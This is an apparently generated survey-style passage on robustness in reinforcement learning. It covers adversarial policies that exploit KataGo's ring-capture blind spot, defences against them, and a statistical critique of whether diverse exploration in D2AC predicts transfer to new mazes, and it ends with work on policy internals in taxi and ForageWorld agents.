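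The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of robot. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the opponent did worse than ordinary wrestlers. The opponent won much less often with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its victim. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could explain part of the difference.

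### A blind spot in KataGo

The humanoids were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead using a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

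The opponent started from random weights and played against frozen versions of KataGo, beginning with weak ones. It could query KataGo's network on any position, and its search used those queries to predict KataGo's replies.

The first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games, and the researchers trained a new one against the protected version.

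| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games played at that setting, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent, but even this much search clearly did not remove the weakness.

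The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

The opponent beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. This is good evidence that the opponent found a specific weakness in KataGo. If it had also beaten amateurs, it might just have been a stronger Go program.

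### Defended Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions that contained such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an opponent took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the convolutional design caused the blind spot.

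| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

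All of these opponents used variants of the ring attack except the one in the first row, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often could not stop another.

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. The figure for the vision transformer also needs careful interpretation, because its opponent took far more computing power to train than the transformer did. Most of that computing power went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting the attack took less than training the transformer.

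These tests show that a network's ability to beat every known attack was poor evidence that it could beat a new one. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish how well a current KataGo would perform against new attacks.

### What training against opponents costs

Training against an opponent can damage abilities the policy already had. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the opponent that lay down, that opponent's win rate fell to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to deal with the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents limited the damage, although the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of episodes, up from 48. New opponents trained against the retrained runners tripped them and won at least as often as the opponent that lay down had originally won.

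The nine-round Go program also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

Keeping old opponents in the training mix is a common precaution. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuers and an evader play half of their episodes against the latest version of the other side and half against a pool of earlier versions. This guards against forgetting, but the pool contains only tactics that have already appeared in training.

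Adversarial training may also do less visible harm to what the agent learns about its alternative actions. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of adversarial training, in which the adversary makes small changes to the agent's observations. The training adds a penalty whenever such a change could alter which action the agent ranks highest.

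One of Korkmaz's proofs uses an example in which the true values of two actions might be 0.005 and 0, so a tiny change in the observation can reverse their order. A network can satisfy the robustness requirement by learning 0.8 and 0.7 instead. The agent still picks the right action, but it overestimates that action's value by a factor of 160.

Korkmaz tested for such errors in three Atari games by forcing trained agents to take their second-ranked or lowest-ranked action in a growing share of states. The table shows the average performance loss across all shares, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score.

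| Game | Ordinary training: second-ranked | Ordinary training: lowest-ranked | Adversarial training: second-ranked | Adversarial training: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

After ordinary training, the lowest-ranked action did more harm than the second-ranked one, as it should, though only barely in Freeway. After adversarial training, the second-ranked action did more harm in all three games. The agents earned similar returns when they chose their own actions, so a reward curve would not have shown the problem. The incorrect ranking could matter if the best action became unavailable, or if another part of the system used the values, as Han and colleagues' caution penalty does.

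Korkmaz concludes that robustness and accurate values are fundamentally in tension. The evidence supports this for methods that penalise sensitivity to small changes in observations. Training against an opponent doesn't require such a penalty, and the experiments didn't include that kind of training. Repeating the forced-action test on the retrained humanoids could show whether they have the same problem.

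### Are these opponents realistic?

One could object that a policy which fails only against an opponent built to defeat it might still do well in practice, since no sensible blocker lies down and no serious Go player uses a strategy that loses to amateurs.

The Go results weaken this objection considerably. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, by contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by two games to one, as the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by securing territory. KataGo was stronger than the best human in ordinary play, and its rating did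 not show that a much weaker player who knew its weakness could beat it.

Ratings have this limitation because they average over the opponents a program happens to meet. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that an agent playing fixed opponents can be rewarded for exploiting their quirks while remaining easy to exploit.

The objection has more force outside zero-sum games. If two agents are supposed to cooperate, an opponent rewarded for lowering its partner's score can refuse to help, and we learn nothing useful about the partner from that. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore require the opponent's behaviour to be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have played. Suppose two agents earn 1 for picking the same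 corridor and 0 for picking different ones, and one of them can block both corridors, in which case each loses 1. The requirement rules out blocking but still allows the opponent to go right when its partner always goes left. In zero-sum games the requirement changes nothing, because hurting the other player is already in the opponent's interest.

Tests on teams need a control too. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) reports that making one team member act randomly can sharply increase failures. So if a team fails after an attacker takes over one of its members, it may have failed only because it lost that member's help.

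### Access and training budget

How much an opponent can learn about its victim strongly affects the result.

| What the opponent could use | Victim | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's actions during training | Humanoid runner | 86% |
| The network's output on any position | KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97% |
| Training against KataGo only | Leela Zero, another Go program | 6% |
| Training against KataGo only | ELF OpenGo, another Go program | 4% |

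The low rates in the last two rows don't mean that those programs were safe, since people have beaten both with the ring attack. The trained opponent kept predicting KataGo's replies, but these programs replied differently.

Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker with full access to a victim's weights could copy the victim and expect to win half the games without any training. A 50 percent win rate is therefore unimpressive for such an attacker, but much more impressive for an opponent that had to learn from scratch with a small fraction of the victim's computing power.

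Training the opponent that beat the May 2024 KataGo took 9 percent as much computing as training KataGo itself, but that is still about ten years on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A tester with a tenth of that computing might have found nothing and called the program robust.

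## Whether diverse behaviour predicts adaptation

Building changed mazes and training opponents takes a lot of work. Testing would take much less work if a measurement from the ordinary environment, such as coverage, could predict how well a policy copes with change. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their predator maze, the algorithm whose agents visited the most places was also the only one whose agents did no worse in an unfamiliar maze. They call this a "potential connection" between exploration and generalisation.

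### Three ways to choose an action

The experiment compares SAC, TD-MPC2 and the researchers' own algorithm, D2AC. All three learn a critic, a network that estimates the expected return after an action, but they use it differently.

SAC trains a second network, the actor, which outputs the centre and width of the bell-shaped distribution from which the agent draws its action. Training rewards the actor for randomness as well as for high value, so that it doesn't narrow its choices too early. TD-MPC2 plans each move by simulating many short sequences of actions with its learned model and shifting its proposals towards those with the highest predicted return.

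D2AC uses a diffusion model as its actor. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it in several steps. Here the result is an action, a pair of coordinates to move towards. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take an action $a$ from the current policy and add noise to it.
2. Remove the noise in a single step, which gives a proposal $\hat a$.
3. Use the critic to calculate which small change to $\hat a$ would raise its value fastest.
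4. Train the network to output the proposal plus that change.

The loss that training minimises is

$$L = \left\lVert \hat a + \nabla_{\hat a} Q(s, \hat a) - D(a + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma;\ s) \right\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the denoising network, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $Q$ is the critic's estimate.

In principle, D2AC's actor can learn two good options at once. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the agent can pass it equally well on either side. A bell-shaped distribution centred between the two sides would put its highest probability on the obstacle, so SAC has to favour one side. In D2AC, training moves proposals on the left further left and proposals on the right further right. The trained actor can then go either way, depending on the noise it starts from. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their agents' action distributions had several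 peaks in the maze.

### Coverage and survival on two maps

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on the map Level 5, for 50,000 steps per run. They measured coverage there and the survival rate over 2,000 episodes. They then moved the agents to Level 9, which they had not seen, without further training. The figures are averages over the five runs, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

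| Coverage on Level 5 | At least 1 visit | At least 10 visits |
|---|---|---|
| D2AC | 44.58 ± 3.16% | 20.04 ± 0.49% |
| SAC | 35.07 ± 6.07% | 10.18 ± 1.18% |
| TD-MPC2 | 31.32 ± 11.64% | 10.09 ± 1.76% |

| Survival rate | Level 5 (trained) | Level 9 (unseen) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2AC | 87.05 ± 4.24% | 90.69 ± 3.56% | +3.64 |
| SAC | 86.37 ± 3.23% | 75.95 ± 7.41% | −10.42 |
| TD-MPC2 | 72.33 ± 1.95% | 62.35 ± 1.36% | −9.98 |

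D2AC and SAC agents survived about equally often on the training map, Level 5, although D2AC's agents visited twice as many places at least ten times. On the new map, D2AC's survival rate was almost 15 points higher. Someone choosing between the two by survival on Level 5 would have had no reason to prefer D2AC.

The paper doesn't define survival precisely. If the survival rate also counts episodes that ran out of time, an agent could raise its score by getting stuck somewhere safe.

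### What five training runs can establish

The published map of one run suggests that each run's survival rate comes from 2,000 episodes. If so, each algorithm has 10,000 test episodes on each level, spread over five runs. For a claim about an algorithm, the sample size is still five, because all the episodes in a run come from the same policy. They show how good that policy is but provide little evidence about what another run would produce.

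With $R$ runs and $E$ episodes per run, the standard error of an algorithm's average survival rate $p$ satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{E}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{runs}}$ is the true spread between policies from different runs. For D2AC on Level 5, chance variation between episodes would give the runs a spread of only about 0.75 points. The observed spread was 4.24, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between policies. Testing each policy for a million episodes would reduce the standard error only from 1.90 points to 1.87. Training five more policies would reduce it to about 1.34.

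Treating the episodes as independent can make a weak result look strong. D2AC's gain of 3.64 points on the new map has a 95 percent range of 2.8 to 4.5 when each episode counts as a separate sample, but the range includes zero when each run counts as one.

The published means and standard deviations are enough for a rough analysis using Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. The range is

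$$\bar x_1 - \bar x_2 \ \pm\ t^{*} \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{5} + \frac{s_2^2}{5}}$$

For D2AC and SAC on Level 9, the square root is 3.68. The multiplier $t^{*}$ is 2.47 rather than the usual 1.96 because there are few runs. The difference is therefore 14.7 ± 9.1 points.

| Comparison of survival rates | Difference, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| D2AC minus SAC, Level 5 | 0.7 | −4.9 to 6.2 |
| D2AC minus SAC, Level 9 | 14.7 | 5.6 to 23.8 |
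| D2AC, Level 9 minus Level 5 | 3.6 | −2.1 to 9.4 |
| SAC, Level 9 minus Level 5 | −10.4 | −19.5 to −1.4 |
| TD-MPC2, Level 9 minus Level 5 | −10.0 | −12.5 to −7.5 |
| D2AC's change minus SAC's change | 14.1 | 4.3 to 23.8 |

D2AC and SAC are indistinguishable on Level 5 but clearly differ on Level 9, where the gap could be anywhere from six to 24 points. D2AC maintained its performance on the new map, but the evidence doesn't establish that it improved.

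The last four rows treat the two levels as separate samples, although the same policies produced both scores. Analysing each policy's own change would be better, but that requires the scores of individual runs. If the D2AC policies' scores on Level 5 and Level 9 had a correlation above about 0.73, the gain of 3.6 points would be distinguishable from zero after all.

Welch's method also assumes that scores from different runs roughly follow a bell curve, which nobody can check from a mean and a standard deviation. A permutation test avoids this assumption by considering all 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five. If D2AC and SAC were equivalent on Level 9, the probability that every run of one would beat every run of the other would be 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent. Publishing the ten scores would let anyone run this test.

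The same caution applies to coverage. D2AC's lead over SAC is clear at ten visits, with a range of 8.4 to 11.3 points, but at one visit the range widens to 2 to 17 points. D2AC's average lead over TD-MPC2 at one visit is larger, at 13.3 points, but ranges from −1 to 27.5 because TD-MPC2's runs differed so much.

The sample for testing whether coverage predicts transfer is even smaller, because the experiment compares only three algorithms. If coverage and transfer were unrelated, the same algorithm would still come first on both a third of the time. SAC and TD-MPC2 also had similar coverage and similar drops, so the experiment effectively compares one algorithm with high coverage to two with low coverage.

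### What changed between the maps

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the level numbers. They may come from the entropy setting that Lai and colleagues use to control clutter in the physical arena, with Level 5 meaning an entropy of 0.5 and Level 9 meaning 0.9. If so, Level 5 has roughly 36 obstacles, as in the main mouse experiments, and Level 9 has about 105. This is an inference, because Lai and colleagues don't use level numbers.

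Three times as many obstacles could make survival easier or harder. The predator chases what it can see, so more cover protects the agent, but the agent also gets less warning and has fewer open paths. Random layouts have the most varied mix of long and short sight lines at an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5, so Level 9 would probably offer fewer places to watch the predator from a distance. Nobody trained an agent on Level 9, so there is no reference score for judging whether D2AC's 90.69 percent is close to the best possible result or well short of it.

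More importantly, the agents apparently couldn't see the walls. As in Han and colleagues' simulation, they observed only their own position and heading, the distance to the goal and any visible predator. D2AC's actor also has no memory, so on Level 9 it applied the same rule for choosing actions from positions that it had learned on Level 5. It couldn't see which routes were open in the new maze, although glimpses of the predator would have given it some indirect information about the walls.

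This makes it doubtful that D2AC coped with the new maze because its strategy was flexible. Zhang and colleagues write that its agents appeared "to adapt more dynamically to predator movements", but they base this on density maps from one run of each algorithm, and density maps can't show how an agent reacts to the predator.

A simpler explanation is that D2AC's agents were better at getting unstuck. Unless the simulator steers agents around walls, an agent that always aims at the same point from the same place may keep pushing against a new obstacle. An agent with noisier choices will soon aim somewhere else and get past. Policy C gets around an obstacle in the two-corridor maze this way, even though it has learned only one corridor. This would be a real benefit of variety, but it would come from jitter, which a much simpler algorithm could provide.

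### Differences other than diversity

D2AC and SAC also have different targets for randomness during training. Both algorithms adjust a bonus for randomness to keep the entropy of their actions near a target, which is 0 nats in D2AC's published settings. The usual default for SAC is minus the number of action dimensions, here −2, and Zhang and colleagues say they kept SAC's default settings. If actions range from −1 to 1 on each axis, an entropy of 0 is equivalent to spreading them evenly over a quarter of the available square, and an entropy of −2 to spreading them evenly over about 3 percent of it. The comparison is rough because D2AC's target applies to a single denoising step, and they don't report how much randomness the agents kept during testing. Still, the difference in entropy targets, which is unrelated to diffusion, could account for some of D2AC's extra coverage, since a threshold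 of ten visits over 2,000 episodes doesn't filter out accidental ones.

D2AC also began training with 200 episodes of random movement, which at 30 steps each would be 6,000 of the 50,000 training steps. That much early experience away from the main routes might improve the agent's value estimates there and so help it cope when a new wall diverts it, however varied its final behaviour is.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that D2AC's critic also helps, because it predicts a distribution of returns, which provides "richer uncertainty information". But the actor learns only from the average of that distribution, so the uncertainty can help it only indirectly, by making the average more accurate. The distribution was also very coarse for this task, because the critic used 201 values spaced two units apart, from −200 to 200. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, every return in the maze lies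 between −1 and 1, so the critic had only the values −2, 0 and 2 to represent them.

TD-MPC2 was at a different disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues ran it in its original non-episodic form, which adds an estimate of later rewards even after the agent has reached the goal or met the predator. They trained SAC and D2AC in an episodic setting, where nothing after the last step of an episode counts. Both rewards in this task come at the end of the episode, so errors in TD-MPC2's estimate could make it harder to distinguish success from capture. The comparison between D2AC and SAC is therefore more informative.

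Training length could also matter. Han and colleagues trained for twice as long, and their SAC and TD-MPC2 agents settled into direct routes. D2AC's agents might do the same with more training.

Removing one component at a time would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues built D1AC, which keeps D2AC's critic but replaces the diffusion actor with one that samples actions from a bell-shaped distribution. D2AC was more likely than not to outperform D1AC on standard control tasks, which suggests that the diffusion actor improves returns there. They don't report D1AC's result in the predator maze.

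Even on the standard tasks, the benefit may come from extra computation rather than from keeping several options open. A four-legged robot trained with five denoising steps earned an average return of 942, compared with 779 with two steps, although the two-step runs varied widely. More steps let the actor refine an action further, which could help even if there is only one good action.

Zhang and colleagues warn that more exploration doesn't guarantee better performance on every task, and that other tasks may favour focused exploitation. They add that the predator maze "specifically rewards strategic diversity". Their Level 5 results don't support this, since SAC survived as often as D2AC with half the coverage at ten visits. Any benefit from diversity appeared only after the map changed.

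### When variety should help

Variety can help only if at least one of the policy's alternatives still works after the change. It also matters whether anything selects that alternative. Suppose a policy takes route $i$ with probability $w_i$, and after the change that route succeeds with probability $s_i$. The success rates without and with selection are

$$S_{\text{blind}} = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{select}} = \max_i s_i$$

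A policy that picks routes at random, without knowing which are blocked, can't do better on average than one that always takes the best of those routes. In the two-corridor maze, if a wall is equally likely to close either corridor, policy B, which picks a corridor at random, does no better on average than policy A, which always goes left.

Selection makes a large difference. Suppose the wall stays in place for ten episodes, and an agent can remember which corridor worked. If it starts with a random corridor and switches after a failure, it succeeds in 9.5 of the ten episodes on average, compared with five for A and five for B.

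An agent can choose a route by seeing which ones are open or remembering which ones failed, or a person can try several policies and keep the best. Sometimes repeated attempts are enough without any further choice, because only one has to succeed.

Variety doesn't help if the change affects every alternative, as a slippery floor might, or if all the alternatives go through the same blocked corridor. It also does little good if the extra behaviours were never competent. Choosing between behaviours by trial and error is useless when the first failure is fatal, as it would be with a real predator.

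D2AC's agents had few ways to choose among routes, because they couldn't see the walls, had no memory and got one attempt per episode. They could react to a visible predator or try again at a blocked spot, but having more routes would not by itself have raised their average. Another possibility is that Level 9 happened to block the routes SAC preferred. The spread between SAC's runs more than doubled on the new map, from 3.23 to 7.41 points, as might happen if the runs favoured different routes and the walls blocked only some of them. Testing the same policies on several more maps would show whether Level 9 was unusually hard for SAC.

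### Training for variety

Earlier researchers built selection into their tests. SMERL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one network to produce several behaviours. It rewards the behaviours for being distinguishable, but only while they earn close to the best return. When the environment changes, such as when a new obstacle appears or a motor fails, the agent tries each behaviour and keeps the one that earns the most. Zahavy and colleagues ran similar tests in 2022 with Domino, their method based on successor features. In both studies, sets of varied behaviours generally coped better with changes than a single policy. These results support combining variety with trial episodes, but they don't show that a varied policy copes better on its first attempt.

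Ibn Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, tested both situations. They started with policies that had learned from expert demonstrations and trained them further by reinforcement learning. This kind of further training often makes a policy concentrate on a few behaviours that already work. Their method, polychromic PPO, scores sets of four trajectories by multiplying average return by diversity:

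$$f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_4) = \left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} R(\tau_i)\right) d(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_4)$$

In grid worlds with several rooms, two trajectories count as distinct if they visit different sets of rooms, and $d$ is the share of trajectories that are distinct. If all four trajectories visit the same rooms, $d$ is 0. All four receive the same learning signal, so training can reinforce an unusual attempt even if it failed.

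The score can also rise when a trajectory fails. GX-Chen and colleagues warned of this problem with rewards that multiply success by diversity. Four successful trajectories that use two different sets of rooms have an average return of 1 and a diversity of 0.5, so their score is 0.5. If one of them instead fails in a third set of rooms, the average return falls to 0.75, but the diversity rises to 0.75 and the score to 0.56.

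In practice, polychromic PPO generally didn't lower success rates. Ibn Hamid and colleagues trained and tested on 50 fixed combinations of layout and mission for each of five tasks, with three seeds per method. They then moved the starting point to other rooms and gave the agent one attempt. The table shows success rates in percent for polychromic PPO, ordinary PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

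| Task | PPO, usual start | PPO, new start | REINFORCE, usual start | REINFORCE, new start | Polychromic, usual start | Polychromic, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 46.2 | 21.1 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 80.2 | 60.6 |
| Pickup | 33.4 | 12.5 | 39.8 | 22.0 | 63.2 | 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 32.2 | 16.6 | 45.4 | 19.3 | 47.0 | 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 38.8 | 26.6 | 33.4 | 22.5 | 45.2 | 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 89.2 | 15.3 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 92.4 | 88.7 |

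Polychromic PPO did best from the new starting points on every task, but it was often already well ahead from the original ones. On Pickup, its success rate fell by 30 points, more than for either alternative, to 53 percent of its original value, compared with 55 percent for REINFORCE.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the methods performed about equally from the usual start. On Synthseq, the gap between REINFORCE and polychromic PPO grew from less than two points at the usual start to 11 points at the new ones. On Four Rooms, ordinary PPO fell from 89.2 to 15.3 percent, far below the 65 percent the policy reached before any reinforcement learning. But REINFORCE reached 82.7 percent there without a diversity reward either, so something else must explain much of PPO's drop. The published averages have no measure of spread, so readers can't analyse them as they can the D2AC results.

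During training, Polychromic PPO returned to states the agent had already visited and ran eight more attempts from each. These restarts give the method the varied trajectories it needs, but they also teach the policy to finish the task from many intermediate positions, which is close to what the test with new starting points requires. A version of PPO that restarts in the same way without the diversity reward would show how much the restarts contributed, but the main comparisons don't include one.

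Ibn Hamid and colleagues also measured pass-at-k, the share of tasks that a policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a policy succeeds with probability $p_j$ on configuration $j$, its expected score over $M$ configurations is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1 - (1 - p_j)^k\right]$$

A policy that always solves half of the configurations and never solves the others scores 50 percent for any $k$. One that solves every configuration 30 percent of the time scores 30 percent with one attempt but 97 percent with ten.

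Polychromic PPO's score kept rising until about 80 attempts, while the scores of PPO and REINFORCE levelled off at around 20 attempts. On Bosslevel, the hardest task, its lead grew to about 15 points by 160 attempts. Given many attempts, REINFORCE solved fewer configurations than the policy it had started from, although it succeeded more often on a single attempt. Further training apparently made it reliable on some configurations and worse on others.

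This is good evidence that the method preserved useful alternatives. But pass-at-k gives full credit if any of k attempts succeeds, so it measures what a policy can do when failed attempts carry no penalty. That suits a program whose answers someone can check, but for an agent facing a predator, the success rate on the first attempt matters much more.

### Separating cause from correlation

Researchers could test the effect of variety directly by changing it in a trained D2AC policy without changing the weights. The variety comes from the random noise that the actor turns into actions, and an experimenter can control that noise. The same policy could play on Level 9 in three ways:

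- With fresh noise at every step, as usual.
- With noise drawn once at the start of each episode and reused at every step, which removes most of the jitter but can keep variety between routes.
- With the same noise in every episode, which removes nearly all the variety that comes from the policy.

If survival drops from about 90 percent only when the noise is the same in every episode, variety between routes matters. If it already drops when the noise stays the same within an episode, the agents were probably benefiting from jitter. If survival hardly changes in any condition, it must depend on what the policy learned during training rather than on the policy's variety at test time.

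The reverse experiment would add noise to trained SAC policies until their coverage on Level 5 matched D2AC's. If the noisier SAC agents also still performed well on Level 9, a diffusion actor would be unnecessary for this purpose. Training D1AC and D2AC with several entropy targets would show whether the actor matters when the policies are equally random.

These tests would need more runs and more maps. With spreads like those on Level 9, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two algorithms takes about 22 runs of each. The maps are a sample too, so the researchers should add a few dozen new layouts with the same amount of clutter and a few dozen with more, and train reference agents on at least some of these layouts. Fixing the predator's starting positions would also help, because they are currently random even with a fixed seed, so two policies never face the same set of pursuits.

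With 22 runs per algorithm, the researchers could also check whether coverage predicts transfer among policies trained with the same algorithm. If the D2AC policies with the widest coverage did no better on new maps than those with the narrowest, coverage would be a poor guide for choosing among D2AC policies, even if D2AC as a whole beat SAC.

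## What a policy's hidden states encode

Coverage, transfer and exploitability describe what a policy does. Different networks can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to examine the networks themselves to find out how they work.

### Identical behaviour, different networks

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used a simulated taxi that has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. All the networks learned from the same examples, so differences in data can't explain any differences between them.

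Passengers appear at random, so recorded episodes might never include the one situation where two policies differ. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out everything each policy could do:

1. Give the network the starting state and note its action.
2. List every state that could follow, with its probability.
3. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.

This produces a Markov chain, a complete list of the states a policy can reach and the probabilities of moving between them. Two policies with the same chain behave identically on the task, and comparing their chains involves no sampling error. Of the 100 policies, 82 had the same chain and always completed the five jobs.

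The researchers then measured how much a small change in each of the ten inputs would affect each network's output, and ranked the inputs by this sensitivity. The rankings differed in, for example, whether the fuel level came above the taxi's position. Sensitivity is a crude measure of what a network relies on. The top input in every published ranking was a marker for the end of the episode, even though it presumably never changes while the taxi is driving.

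Next, they increased the number of jobs for five policies that had behaved identically. The table shows how often each completed all its jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 88% | 42% | 5% |
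| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The policies agreed in every state they could reach during five jobs, but longer tasks led to states where they disagreed. For tasks of up to seven jobs, choosing each action by a vote among the policies worked better than picking one at random. At eight jobs the vote always failed, although policy 2 alone succeeded 23 percent of the time.

Gross and colleagues also report 100 percent success, even with ten jobs, when the five policies are combined so that the taxi may take any action at least one of them would choose. This is a best case, because a program with a full model of the environment chose among the allowed actions. The result shows that at least one policy always suggested a good action, but a real taxi would still need a way to recognise it.

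The sensitivity rankings don't seem to predict which policies fail. Policies 4 and 5 have the same ranking except for the order of the taxi's two coordinates, yet with seven jobs one succeeds 18 percent of the time and the other 94 percent. This comparison assumes that the paper numbers its policies consistently.

### The world and the agent

The taxi policies had no memory. A recurrent agent gives researchers more to examine because its hidden state holds whatever it remembers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld to study such agents where memory matters. The arena is a 96-by-96 grid of cells with a new layout in every episode. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, about 1 percent of the arena.

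The agent has to manage its health, food, water and energy. It eats cows, which spread out from fixed places. Once it has eaten the cows in one patch, it must go elsewhere until more appear. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight. Sleep restores energy, but the agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. An episode can last 100,000 steps, though even skilled agents usually die sooner.

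The reward at each step depends on whether each of the four levels is above 5, half of its maximum:

$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \text{sign}(\text{health} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{food} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{drink} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{energy} - 5)\big)$$

The sign is 1 for a level above 5 and −1 for a level below 5, so an agent with all four levels high receives 0.5. According to the paper's text, the agent receives a positive reward only in that case, but the formula also gives 0.3 when one level is low and 0.1 when two are. The agent can therefore neglect one need for a while and keep 60 percent of its reward, although hunger and thirst eventually damage its health.

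The agent's network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent design, with 512 units. It trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. Partway through training, the researchers removed 90 percent of the recurrent network's weights, which they compare to the sparse wiring of animal brains. They also gave the network an extra task, which was to output its position relative to its starting point. Training penalised the squared error:

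$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the predicted position and $p_t$ is the true one. The agent never received its true position as an input, so it had to track its own movements. The researchers chose this task's weight in training partly based on how well the network then encoded position, which affects how to interpret the results.

### Exploration, choice of patch and stages of learning

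In a new arena, trained agents first looped out from the starting point and back, each time in a different direction and generally further than the last. After covering most of the arena, they usually travelled directly between food patches they had already found. The reward contains no bonus for exploring, and a reward curve could not have revealed this pattern. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees, but only by eye.

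They also grouped short stretches of movement by step length and turning angle. This gave three types: short moves, mostly near food; medium ones, often with a predator present; and long-distance travel.

To study how agents choose a patch, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The model predicts whether an agent returned to a patch, based on its past visits there. The researchers treated each decision as happening 50 steps before the agent ate. The table converts the published coefficients into changes in the odds. Each change is for one standard deviation of a factor, assuming the researchers put all the factors on a common scale, as the similar standard errors suggest.

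| Factor | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a return |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 | −45% |
| Number of cows seen there | 0.53 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's predicted position there | 0.09 | +10% |
| Predator encounters | −0.09 | −9% |
| Earlier eating there | −0.08 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.06 | −6% |
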